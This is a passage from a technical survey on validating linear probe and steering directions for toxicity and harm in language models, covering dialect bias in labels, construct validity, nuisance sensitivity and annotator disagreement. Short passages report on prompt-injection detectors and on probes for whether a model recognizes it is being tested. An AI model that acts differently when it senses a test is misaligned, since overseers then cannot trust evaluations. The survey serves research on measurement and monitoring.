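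The labels still came from dataset membership, so the improvement must have come from changes in the model's hidden states. This is the best evidence that a direction can pick up some information about harm even when the examples are poorly chosen. But the cleaned requests mention bread instead of the bombs in the malicious ones, so a model that had only learned which words are associated with danger would also improve on this test. Maruyama and Pace didn't test harmless questions that contain such words.

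*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested such questions and concluded that probes for harmful requests "only partly" pick up meaning beyond the words themselves. The probes clearly beat a method based on words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

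David and Fomin tried to improve the hidden states by appending a short instruction that asked the model to classify the user's request, then reading the hidden state after it. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to sort requests into meaningless classes called "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". Naming the real classes helped more at a cutoff that flagged only 1% of harmless requests, where the share of HarmBench requests that the Llama probe caught rose from 24% to 45%.

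Even without the instruction, their Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 on HarmBench. For the same model, the probes of Wang and colleagues caught at most 42% of the AdvBench requests and 29% of the HarmBench requests. AUROC and detection rate aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier drop in performance came from training on only one malicious dataset and using a fixed cutoff.

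The classification instruction also made directions from different datasets more similar in Gemma. Without it, directions computed from different sources of malicious requests were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. With it, the average was 0.90. The instruction therefore made something common to the sources much easier to find. That could plausibly be harm, but it could also be a typical way of writing malicious requests, and David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that their probe reads "ground-truth harmfulness".

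These models probably represent something about harm beyond individual words, and the probes in Wang and colleagues' experiments isolated it poorly. Nobody has shown that a better direction separates harm from blunt or alarming wording. The replies also concern requests to chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about directions computed from toxic comments.

### Harmless look-alikes in the training data

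An obvious remedy for these shortcuts is to include harmless texts that look harmful, but the choice of texts matters a great deal.

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of examples. One mixture included indirect, direct and blunt versions of harmful requests but only ordinary harmless ones. The guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, compared with 0.6% before retraining. When the harmless requests also came in all three versions, the guard flagged 1.1% of the indirectly worded ones and caught 89% of a set of indirect harmful requests, up from 24% before retraining.

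Karne then added 1,350 harmless look-alikes from an existing benchmark to a simpler mixture that contained the harmful requests only in their original wording. The guard had caught 42% of indirect harmful requests before the addition and caught 4% after it. The look-alikes were mostly indirect requests on sensitive topics, all labeled safe, so the guard learned to treat that kind of wording as harmless.

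Adding look-alikes can also fix errors on only the examples a researcher thought of. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. The detectors scored legitimate discussions of security that contained no such instructions as near-certain attacks. Training with look-alikes almost eliminated false alarms on the benchmark's own curated examples, but most false alarms on examples from outside sources remained, and adding more look-alikes didn't close the gap.

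## Testing what a direction measures

Held-out labels share the training labels' mistakes, so researchers have to test a direction against something else to find out what it responds to. Psychologists in the 1950s faced a similar problem with tests for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

### Validity without a perfect standard

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers have to investigate construct validity whenever no available standard fully defines the quality they want to measure. In one example, a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, so if the test and the rating disagree, the rating could easily be wrong. Similarly, if a concept direction disagrees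 with a toxicity label from a crowd worker who has read one sentence, the label could easily be wrong.

A measure can still become better than the standard it started from. People first judged heat by touch, and the mercury thermometer roughly agreed with them. But observers agreed with one another about thermometer readings, and the readings were more regular than judgments by touch, with nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. The thermometer eventually replaced touch as the standard. A direction could likewise come to measure a concept better than its labels do, but showing this would take evidence beyond agreement with the labels.

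Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is defined as unrelated to arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores comes from something other than creativity.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that validating a measure requires two kinds of evidence. The measure should agree with different ways of measuring the same trait (convergent evidence) and should not agree strongly with measures of other traits (discriminant evidence). In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected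 something common to all of a classmate's ratings, perhaps how much the classmate liked the child.

Campbell and Fiske also distinguished reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. By that standard, agreement between Detoxify and a direction computed from Jigsaw's comments is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

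Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems. They warn that agreement with a poorly tested measure creates a false sense of security. For example, a score for the risk of reoffending that uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes would probably agree with other scores that do the same, even though none of them would distinguish arrests from crimes.

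Their example of a discriminant failure comes from American hospitals, which used models to choose patients for extra care. Many of the models used patients' expected costs as a stand-in for their needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, even though Black Americans have worse health on average. Costs depend on access to care as well as on need, and Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs. Similarly, a toxicity label can depend on dialect as well as on harm.

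Psychologists mostly have to rely on correlations between tests, but a researcher studying a concept direction can edit a text and score it again. The evidence is convergent if the score changes when the concept does, and discriminant if the score stays the same when only a nuisance attribute changes.

### Two perfect scores

Klein gives a short proof that accuracy can't supply the discriminant evidence. Let T be 1 if a text has the target concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 if it has the nuisance attribute and 0 otherwise. Compare two scores:

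s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Suppose T is harm, N is African American English (AAE), and α is 0.8. Under s₂, harmless texts score 0 or 0.8 and harmful texts score 1 or 1.8, depending on dialect. Every harmful text still scores above every harmless one, so both s₁ and s₂ have an AUROC of 1. But translating a harmless text into AAE leaves s₁ unchanged and raises s₂ from 0 to 0.8. A monitor that used s₂ with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag every AAE text, including the harmless ones.

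To measure this dependence, Klein defines

nuisance sensitivity = (average change in score when an edit flips only the nuisance) / (average score gap between texts with and without the concept)

The sensitivity is positive if the score moves toward the value that went with the concept in training. A sensitivity of 0 means that changing the nuisance causes no net movement in the score, and 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the concept does. For s₂, the sensitivity equals α. In the worked example, where structured errors turned the direction toward dialect, the sensitivity was 0.29.

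### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein measured nuisance sensitivity in four settings:

- Restaurant reviews, where the concept was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food.
- Short biographies, where the concept was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance was gender.
- Amazon product reviews, where the concept was a negative opinion and the nuisance was negation, such as "not" or "never".
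- The same kind of product reviews, with first-person words such as "I" as the nuisance.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each setting and model, Klein computed scores in 70 standard ways, combining seven layers with ten methods: the difference of means, five versions of logistic regression, and four versions of partial least squares, another linear method. In the main tests, the training texts were chosen so that 90% of those with the concept also had the nuisance and 90% of those without the concept also lacked the nuisance.

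Crowd workers had already written edited versions of the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, a language model made the edits, for instance changing "doesn't work" to "fails". Two language models then compared each original with its edited version, without labels showing which was which. Klein kept an edit only if both models rated the concept as unchanged and the text as still fluent, with no other major change in meaning. Both models also had to rate the nuisance as changed, except in the product reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this. The share of edits that passed ranged from 41% for restaurant reviews to 93% for biographies.

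Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms to show how far a score moves when the wording changes but neither the concept nor the nuisance does. They typically moved the score by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the two classes.

The table gives the results for Qwen. "Equally accurate" methods are those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the highest AUROC, within a margin of 0.01. The last three columns give the nuisance sensitivity of the method a researcher would choose under each of three selection rules.

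| Setting | Best AUROC | Sensitivity of equally accurate methods | Chosen for accuracy | Chosen on conflicting texts | Chosen on conflicting texts, with nuisance removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Opinion / negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Opinion / first person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

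Rewriting only what a restaurant review said about the food moved its "service" score 83% of the way to the opposite class under the most sensitive of the equally accurate methods. Accuracy was a poor predictor of this sensitivity. Among methods with competitive accuracy, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting and model.

Convergent evidence didn't reveal the problem either. When an edit changed a restaurant review's opinion of the service, the scores from the most accurate methods all shifted strongly, by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between the classes. Their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. Checking only that a score rises with harm would therefore show little about whether it also rises with dialect.

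The sensitivity came mainly from the training examples. When the nuisance was equally common in both classes of the training data, sensitivity for biographies and product reviews fell to within 0.08 of zero. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person words are about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64% and 30%). But when Klein linked both to negative opinions equally strongly in the training data, the probes relied more on first-person words.

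For restaurant reviews, some sensitivity remained (0.02 to 0.28 in Qwen). The reason seems to be that the directions for service and food overlap in the hidden states, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. If a concept adds c to the hidden state and a nuisance adds d, even a perfect direction v = c has a sensitivity of

(c·d) / (c·c)

This equals the cosine between c and d when they have the same length. In the worked example, we assumed that the harm and dialect directions were at right angles. If they are not at right angles in a real model, the score along the plain difference of means will change with dialect, even with perfect labels and balanced data.

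### Balancing and selecting with faulty labels

Klein treats the concept labels as correct, so it matters whether these remedies still work when they aren't. In the worked example, one of them does. Suppose a researcher resamples the texts so that half of each labeled group is in AAE. Harmful texts then make up 50% of the toxic group and 1.3% of the non-toxic group, so the direction is 0.49c, with no dialect term at all. (Simply adding AAE texts, without balancing each labeled group, made the problem worse.)

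Balancing AAE across the two groups works here because the worked example assumes that the labeler flags harmless AAE texts at random. But real classifiers tend to flag the ones with particular words. Even if both groups contain equal amounts of AAE, the AAE texts in the toxic group will have more of those words, so the direction will still score AAE texts that contain them as more toxic.

The second remedy is to choose the method that best ranks texts in which the concept and the nuisance conflict. For toxicity, this would mean ranking harmful standard-English texts above harmless AAE texts. This remedy requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. Where the most accurate method was sensitive, this choice lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Sensitivity fell further when the candidates included probes that first projected out the nuisance (last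 column of the table), and the average loss in AUROC was at most 0.007.

If the labeler is biased, this test leaves out the texts needed to reveal the bias. The 360 harmless AAE texts that the labeler flagged would count as toxic AAE, so they would not appear among the conflicting texts. Someone has to relabel them before the test can detect the problem.

The edits have their own weakness, since language models decided which ones to keep. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine the use of language models as judges.

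For restaurant reviews, Klein compared the two judges with human labels. Of the pairs that both judges accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs. The product reviews had no human labels, and two other language models marked 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong. The ranking of methods by sensitivity stayed much the same whichever judges' decisions Klein used, so bad edits probably don't explain the main result.

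### The toxicity test

An appendix applies the same measurements to Civil Comments. The concept was toxicity, as labeled by crowd workers, and the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two were strongly linked in the training data, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.932 in Qwen and 0.940 in Gemma, which most researchers would consider good.

Although these probes gave the most accurate toxicity scores, they failed on the conflicting texts. They usually ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. The toxic comment scored higher only 35–41% of the time in Qwen and 29–43% in Gemma.

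Klein created the 90% link by resampling, and it is probably much stronger than the link in most collections of comments. When mentions were equally common in both classes, the probes ranked the conflicting comments correctly 81–84% of the time. With this balance, the best AUROC in Qwen was 0.829, which suggests that much of the earlier accuracy came from detecting who the comment was about.

Changing only the group in a comment was difficult. Klein replaced words for Muslims and LGBTQ people with words for Christians and straight people, and also made some of the reverse replacements. Both judges accepted only 13% of the first kind and 29% of the second. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "the baker discriminated against the gay couple", for example, changes the claim as well as the group. The poor rankings come from real comments, so they don't depend on these edits. But the low acceptance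 rates are a reason to be careful when using identity swaps to test toxicity directions. Dialect should be easier to test, since a good translation between AAE and standard English keeps the claim the same.

### Accurate probes that learned something else

In image models, a probe can detect a concept well without being trained on any pictures of it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 objects. For each object, they then collected pictures that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect those pictures. The second probes detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

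Ordinary probes and the difference of means both seem to have relied heavily on backgrounds, such as the grass around a horse. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from about 83% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Some of that drop may have occurred because the edited pictures looked unnatural. The difference of means scored slightly lower, at 54%, and more training examples didn't improve it, though they did improve the ordinary probes.

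The same approach could work for toxicity. A researcher could compute a second direction by contrasting harmless texts that a classifier wrongly flags with other harmless texts. If this direction nearly matched the toxicity vector, much of the toxicity vector would have to come from something other than harm.

The wording around the examples can matter as much as the examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers compute these directions by comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each prompt and tried all 36 pairs with the same task texts.

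Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with an average of 0.375 (an angle of about 68 degrees) for two directions from different pairs of wordings. The choice of wording also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, scores correlated positively with size in 21 of the 36 combinations and negatively in the other 15. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between the models.

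Noël deliberately varied the wordings, so a typical set of studies might disagree less. However, two published studies with opposite conclusions about model size both reported correlations within the range Noël found. Adding more tasks barely helped, because the same wording affected all of them. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models would need about nine wordings, and possibly many more.

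Noël also builds control directions with no meaningful content by taking the difference between the two prompts in each pair, reversing the sign of each difference at random, and averaging the results. For one of the published studies, these directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. The score depended on choosing the best layer, and even a meaningless direction will do fairly well at one of many layers.

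These results matter for proposals to use probes to measure concepts. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used probes to measure whether financial texts discuss environmental, social or governance matters. Their best probe matched experts' labels for 95.1% of the sentences in the environmental set. They put each sentence into a fixed prompt, which they chose from several candidates by accuracy. Two such prompts could be equally accurate but give different weights to the topic and to something that accompanies it, such as the style of a company report.

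### Why steering needs its own test

A direction that measures harm well may have little effect when used to steer the model. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's predicted next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the predicted token. When they removed the features that mattered only to the next token, the prediction changed every time and the average score stayed almost unchanged, at 101.8.

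The experiment covered only one token, so it doesn't rule out effects on longer passages, and some features contributed to both. It still shows that a toxicity score can fall sharply while the model's immediate output stays the same. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar result for "capitulation", in which models flip their answers. Removing a direction with a validation score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, had no effect on behavior, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing a third, which scored 0.778, reduced the flips by 4.8 percentage points.

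Steering can also change more than a direction appears to measure. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of two small models. Judged by correlations, most features responded to only one concept. The researchers then steered with the best feature for each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed:

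selectivity = (change in the intended concept) / (sum of the changes in the other concepts)

In Gemma-2-2B, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.67, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. The side effects were spread over several concepts, and some features were much more selective than others. The sentences were simple and artificial, and probes rather than readers judged the results. But the exact labels and small number of concepts made the concepts easier to separate. If steering with a feature that looks specific to tense can change sentiment, steering with a toxicity direction could change dialect, even if the direction does not respond to dialect when used as a monitor.

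### A test plan for a toxicity direction

A direction meant to represent harm needs at least three sets of paired texts.

1. **Changes in harm.** The two texts differ in harm but not in dialect, such as "Hope you get home safe" and "Hope you don't get home safe". Half the pairs should be in AAE. Some harmful versions should contain alarming words and others, like this one, should not.
2. **Changes in dialect.** The two texts are both harmless and say the same thing in AAE and in standard English. They should differ in vocabulary as well as grammar, because Harris and colleagues found that word choice caused more of the classifiers' errors. "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday" would be a suitable pair.
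3. **Placebo paraphrases.** The wording changes but the harm and the dialect don't. These edits should alter about as many words as the dialect edits do, or the comparison will make dialect look more important than it is.

People who speak both varieties should write or check the pairs, and both versions should come from the same kind of writer, human or machine. Xu and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to select harmless AAE texts, but researchers running this test should not. Judging whether an edit changed the harm also requires a standard other than the classifier.

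The researcher then scores every text with v·h and computes

dialect sensitivity = average of (AAE score − standard-English score) / average of (harmful score − harmless score)

The placebo result uses the same denominator. Because increases and decreases can cancel out, the researcher should also report the average absolute change for each set. Another test uses the conflicting texts to measure how often a harmful standard-English text scores higher than a harmless AAE one.

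The table shows the results this plan would give for the difference of means in the worked example, with noise of 0.3 in every direction. In the last column, dialect affects the hidden state twice as much as harm does.

| Test | Ideal result | Equal effects | Dialect effect twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score increase when harm is added, in standard deviations of the noise | Large | 3.2 | 2.9 |
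| Dialect sensitivity | 0 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| Average placebo change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful standard English ranked above harmless AAE | 1 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| All harmful texts ranked above all harmless texts | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

In both cases, the score changes clearly with harm and doesn't change with the placebo edits. With equal effects, the overall ranking is nearly perfect, and only the dialect pairs show the problem clearly. The test doesn't need to be very large. If the noise in the two texts of each pair is independent, 200 pairs of each kind would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.36 for the dialect sensitivity. With 50 pairs, the interval would be 0.17 to 0.42.

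The researcher should repeat the scoring with directions computed from several sets of examples and, if the method uses a prompt, from several wordings of the prompt. A control direction with randomly reversed signs would show which results could arise by chance. For a monitor, the researcher should also measure the false-alarm rate in each dialect at the cutoff the monitor will use.

If anyone will steer with the direction, the next step is to compare the model's behavior with and without it. One simple measure is how much worse steering makes the model at predicting harmless AAE, beyond any loss on the matching standard English:

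extra loss = [L₁(AAE) − L₀(AAE)] − [L₁(SE) − L₀(SE)]

L₁ is the average loss per token with steering, L₀ is the loss without it, and SE stands for standard English. The ideal result is zero. For the strongest detoxification that Xu and colleagues tested, the extra loss was nearly 5, which is very large. Steering with a random direction of the same length would show how much of any loss comes from disturbing the model in general. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, which makes sense here too.

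A model can predict AAE well and still avoid writing it, so a low extra loss isn't sufficient. Readers who know both dialects should also compare continuations of matched prompts without knowing which ones came from the steered model. They should judge whether the text is harmful, whether it makes sense, and whether it keeps the dialect of the prompt. If steering reduces harm equally in both dialects and the other ratings don't drop, that is good evidence that it does what its name suggests.

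The passing score depends on how the direction is used. A sensitivity of 0.05 might be acceptable in a tool that sorts comments for human review, but not in one that deletes posts automatically. A good result applies only to the model, layer and kinds of text tested. Klein describes passing such tests as necessary evidence for a claim about what a direction measures, but not proof of construct validity.

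A direction could pass every dialect test and still react to friendly swearing, mentions of gay people or questions about killing a computer process. Each of these needs its own pairs. For reclaimed slurs, the pairs would have to include the surrounding conversation.

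## Defining the concept independently of the classifier

The pairs in the test plan are only as reliable as the judgment of harm behind them, and that judgment can't come from the labeler whose errors are in question. A researcher can correct the old labels, keep each annotator's labels separate, model how each annotator decides, or look for the concept inside the language model without labels, but each option still depends on somebody's judgment.

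### Correcting the labels

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared fixing a classifier with fixing its labels in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They used the Founta tweets, merged "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic class, and trained several classifiers. One debiasing method trained the classifier alongside a simpler model whose only input was the tweet's estimated dialect, to make the main classifier rely less on dialect. Other methods discarded two thirds of the training tweets, for example the ones easiest to classify.

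For relabeling, they assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave GPT-3 four sample translations and used it to translate the AAE tweets. If workers had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier labeled its translation non-toxic, the researchers changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets originally labeled toxic, or 12%.

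| Training data | Non-toxic AAE tweets flagged | Gap in flagging between Black and white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Original labels, with dialect debiasing | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Easily predicted tweets removed | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| Only the hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabeled tweets | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Relabeling did best on both measures. The last column comes from separate tweets by people who had reported their race, and treating it as a measure of bias assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. Keeping only the hardest tweets weakened the correlation between AAE and toxic labels more than relabeling did, to 0.29 compared with 0.35, but the resulting classifier still flagged more harmless AAE than the one trained on relabeled tweets. So correcting wrong labels seems to help in some way besides weakening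 the correlation.

The new labels were synthetic, though. The classifiers that judged the translations had learned from the original workers' labels, so any mistake that applied equally to both dialects remained. One tweet that told someone to take a day off kept its toxic label because GPT-3's translation kept a swear word. GPT-3 could also have removed real abuse along with the dialect. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. The test set used the workers' labels, so flagging a harmless AAE tweet didn't count as an error if workers had called it toxic. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend using annotators who speak AAE and translations written by people.

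In the worked example, a perfect version of this correction would reduce the error rate on harmless AAE texts from 20% to 5%, the rate for other texts. The toxic group would still contain 450 harmless texts, but 20% of each labeled group would now be in AAE, so the dialect term would disappear and the harm term would rise from 0.544 to 0.655. Relabeling only 12% of the AAE texts labeled toxic, even if every change were right, would reduce the effect of dialect from 29% to 22% of the effect of harm. This method also fixes only errors that someone already suspects, because the researcher has to know which attribute to remove by translation.

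### Keeping annotators' labels separate

Most datasets have three to five ratings per text and reduce them to a majority vote. If 40% of the possible raters would call a text unsafe, five randomly chosen raters will produce a majority for "unsafe" 32% of the time. The label then depends heavily on which raters were chosen, and if the dataset keeps only the majority vote, nobody can tell such a text from one that all the raters agreed on.

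*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough ratings to avoid this. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 13 to 25 people from each of five racial or ethnic groups. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of "unsafe". About a third of the ratings were "unsafe".

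Safety experts had also labeled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe for 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened for 4%. The experts were the in-house staff who write the rating guidelines, so their labels also reflect one company's policy, and some of the disagreement may come from that policy rather than from harm the crowd missed.

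With separate labels, a researcher can compute a difference of means for each annotator or group. An invented example shows how much disagreement a majority vote can hide. Of 1,000 texts, 100 are threats that every annotator calls toxic, 100 are demeaning jokes that the same 30% of annotators call toxic, and the rest are texts that nobody calls toxic. Suppose threats and jokes add equally long vectors to the hidden state, at right angles to each other. The majority's direction has a threat term of 1 and a joke term of −0.11, because all the jokes are in the non-toxic group. A monitor built on this direction would score a demeaning joke as slightly less toxic than a text that nobody calls toxic. The minority's direction has a term of 0.5 for each, and the two directions are 51 degrees apart. Weighting each text by the share of annotators who called it toxic gives 0.77 for threats and 0.15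 for jokes, which retains some of the minority's view.

Keeping each rater's labels separate preserves raters' mistakes as well as their views. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully distinguish sincere disagreement from rater error or a badly designed task.

### Modeling how each annotator decides

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to make that distinction without asking annotators to explain themselves, since people's explanations often don't match how they decided. They build an "annotator policy model" for each annotator by listing which concepts are present in a text, such as a weapon or a drug, and then fitting a simple model that predicts the annotator's labels from that list. The simple model can be a logistic regression with no negative weights or a set of rules, such as "unsafe if the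 text has A and B, or C". Because every annotator's model uses the same concepts, a researcher can compare the annotators' rules directly.

To define the concepts, the researchers had GPT-4o read BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and list words and phrases relevant to safety. They removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into 483 concepts, which GPT-4o named (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition"). A Google embedding model then labeled each text with about ten concepts on average.

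They first tested the method on labels from five language models and reported accuracy above 80%. However, the logistic regressions exceeded 80% for only three of the five models on one dataset (matching 73% to 82% of the labels) and for none on the other (74% to 79%). A more convincing test used GPT-4o as two artificial annotators, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models correctly showed which annotator ignored which topic.

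The researchers then applied the method to DICES, with a new concept list that also described what the user and the chatbot were doing. They compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels and found several kinds of disagreement:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This was a mistake about the instructions.
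- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't make clear whether that was acceptable.
- Groups also differed in ways that looked like differences in values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it.

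Sorting disagreements this way is useful because each kind calls for a different response. Unclear instructions need rewriting, while a difference in values needs a decision about whose view to use. The fitted models only produce rules, and researchers decide whether a rule represents a mistake, an ambiguity or a value. Oesterling and colleagues say that the models show what annotators disagree about, not why, and that ambiguity and values are hard to separate because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

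Their design would also work badly for the errors that matter most to toxicity directions. It assumes that nothing in a text can make it safer, so each rule can only add reasons to call a text unsafe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model to cover harms the majority overlooks. That makes sense for the demeaning jokes above. But with AAE and reclaimed slurs, the overlooked view is usually that a text is harmless, and adding rules can't represent that view. The concept list would need separate entries for hostile and friendly uses of the same slur, and a language model would have to tell them apart.

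### Methods that need no labels

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, computed a gender direction "without labeled data" by using the model's own predictions. They gave the model a sentence, asked which gender it described, and computed

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

for the next word of its answer. Texts with a score above 0.05 formed the female group, texts below −0.05 the male group, and the rest a neutral group with average hidden state h₀. For the female group, the weighted average is

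v_F = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s

The male average has the same form. The direction is the difference between the two averages, after scaling each to length 1.

In eight models, the position of new texts along this direction correlated with s at 0.85 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for an ordinary difference of means. This is good evidence that the direction captures what the model predicts, but it is no evidence that the predictions are right, because s is used both to define the groups and to evaluate the direction.

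People still made several choices that determine what "gender" means here. They picked the female and male words and wrote the questions. ChatGPT had written the sentences to reflect gender stereotypes. The method also places everything on one line from male to female, which the researchers acknowledge is an oversimplification. Cyberey and colleagues used this method in a later audit to find a "race" direction, but they chose texts in African American English and white mainstream English, so dialect stood in for race.

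A toxicity version would presumably ask the model whether each text was toxic. The model would then label the texts, and those with the most extreme scores would affect the direction most. If the model gave a harmless AAE sentence a very high toxicity score, that sentence would affect the direction more than a correctly labeled text with a less extreme score.

Sparse autoencoders postpone the question of meaning until after training. The network computes

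f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

and learns to make ĥ close to the hidden state h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Nobody has to label a text as toxic for this, which is a real advantage: a researcher who gives a feature the wrong name can rename it without recomputing anything.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a typical procedure for naming features. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the 40 passages that most strongly activated a feature and had it write an explanation, which a language model then scored. Explaining 540 features cost about $5, and scoring the explanations cost $45. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of process "self-referential" because language models both write and grade the explanations, and there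 is no correct answer to compare them with. Different models often write contradictory explanations of the same feature. The paper's own system compares explanations from three models and has people inspect doubtful cases, although the paper notes that agreement between models may only reflect a shared bias.

The grading has problems too, because a high score on one common test is weak evidence that a feature's explanation is right. In this test, a language model reads the explanation and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored runs of the test for 500 features of GPT-2. A rule that looked only at whether the middle word was marked scored 0.979, while the language models, which had the explanation, scored 0.838 (chance is 0.5). Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. The language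 models rarely seemed to use this shortcut. In a different test Chen ran, a model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly each word in a passage activates the feature. On passages cut so that a word's position revealed almost nothing about its activation, one model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activations, compared with 0.01 when the explanations were shuffled, so the explanations do contain information about the features.

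A researcher who wants to suppress insults might choose a feature that a language model has named "insults". If the feature also responds to joking between friends and the model missed the difference, the researcher introduces the mistake by choosing that feature. Researchers can also choose features by how well they separate labeled texts, as in *CircuitSteer*, but then the choice depends on the original labels again, including any errors in them.

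A suitable feature may not exist. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) looked for features related to race in a model that judged mortgage applications. It found none, although steering had shown that racial information affected the model's decisions. The information may have been spread over many features.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, likewise point out that an ordinary sparse autoencoder isn't guaranteed to have a toxicity feature. They forced one into existence by adding a second term to the training loss:

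loss = reconstruction error + error in predicting the label from one chosen feature

The labels were the Perspective scores in RealToxicityPrompts, and every word in a prompt got the whole prompt's score. Suppressing the feature in Llama-3-8B reduced Perspective toxicity scores by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for the most toxic prompts. The feature is easier to find than an ordinary one, but it depends on Perspective just as the directions that Lee and colleagues computed from Jigsaw's comments do.

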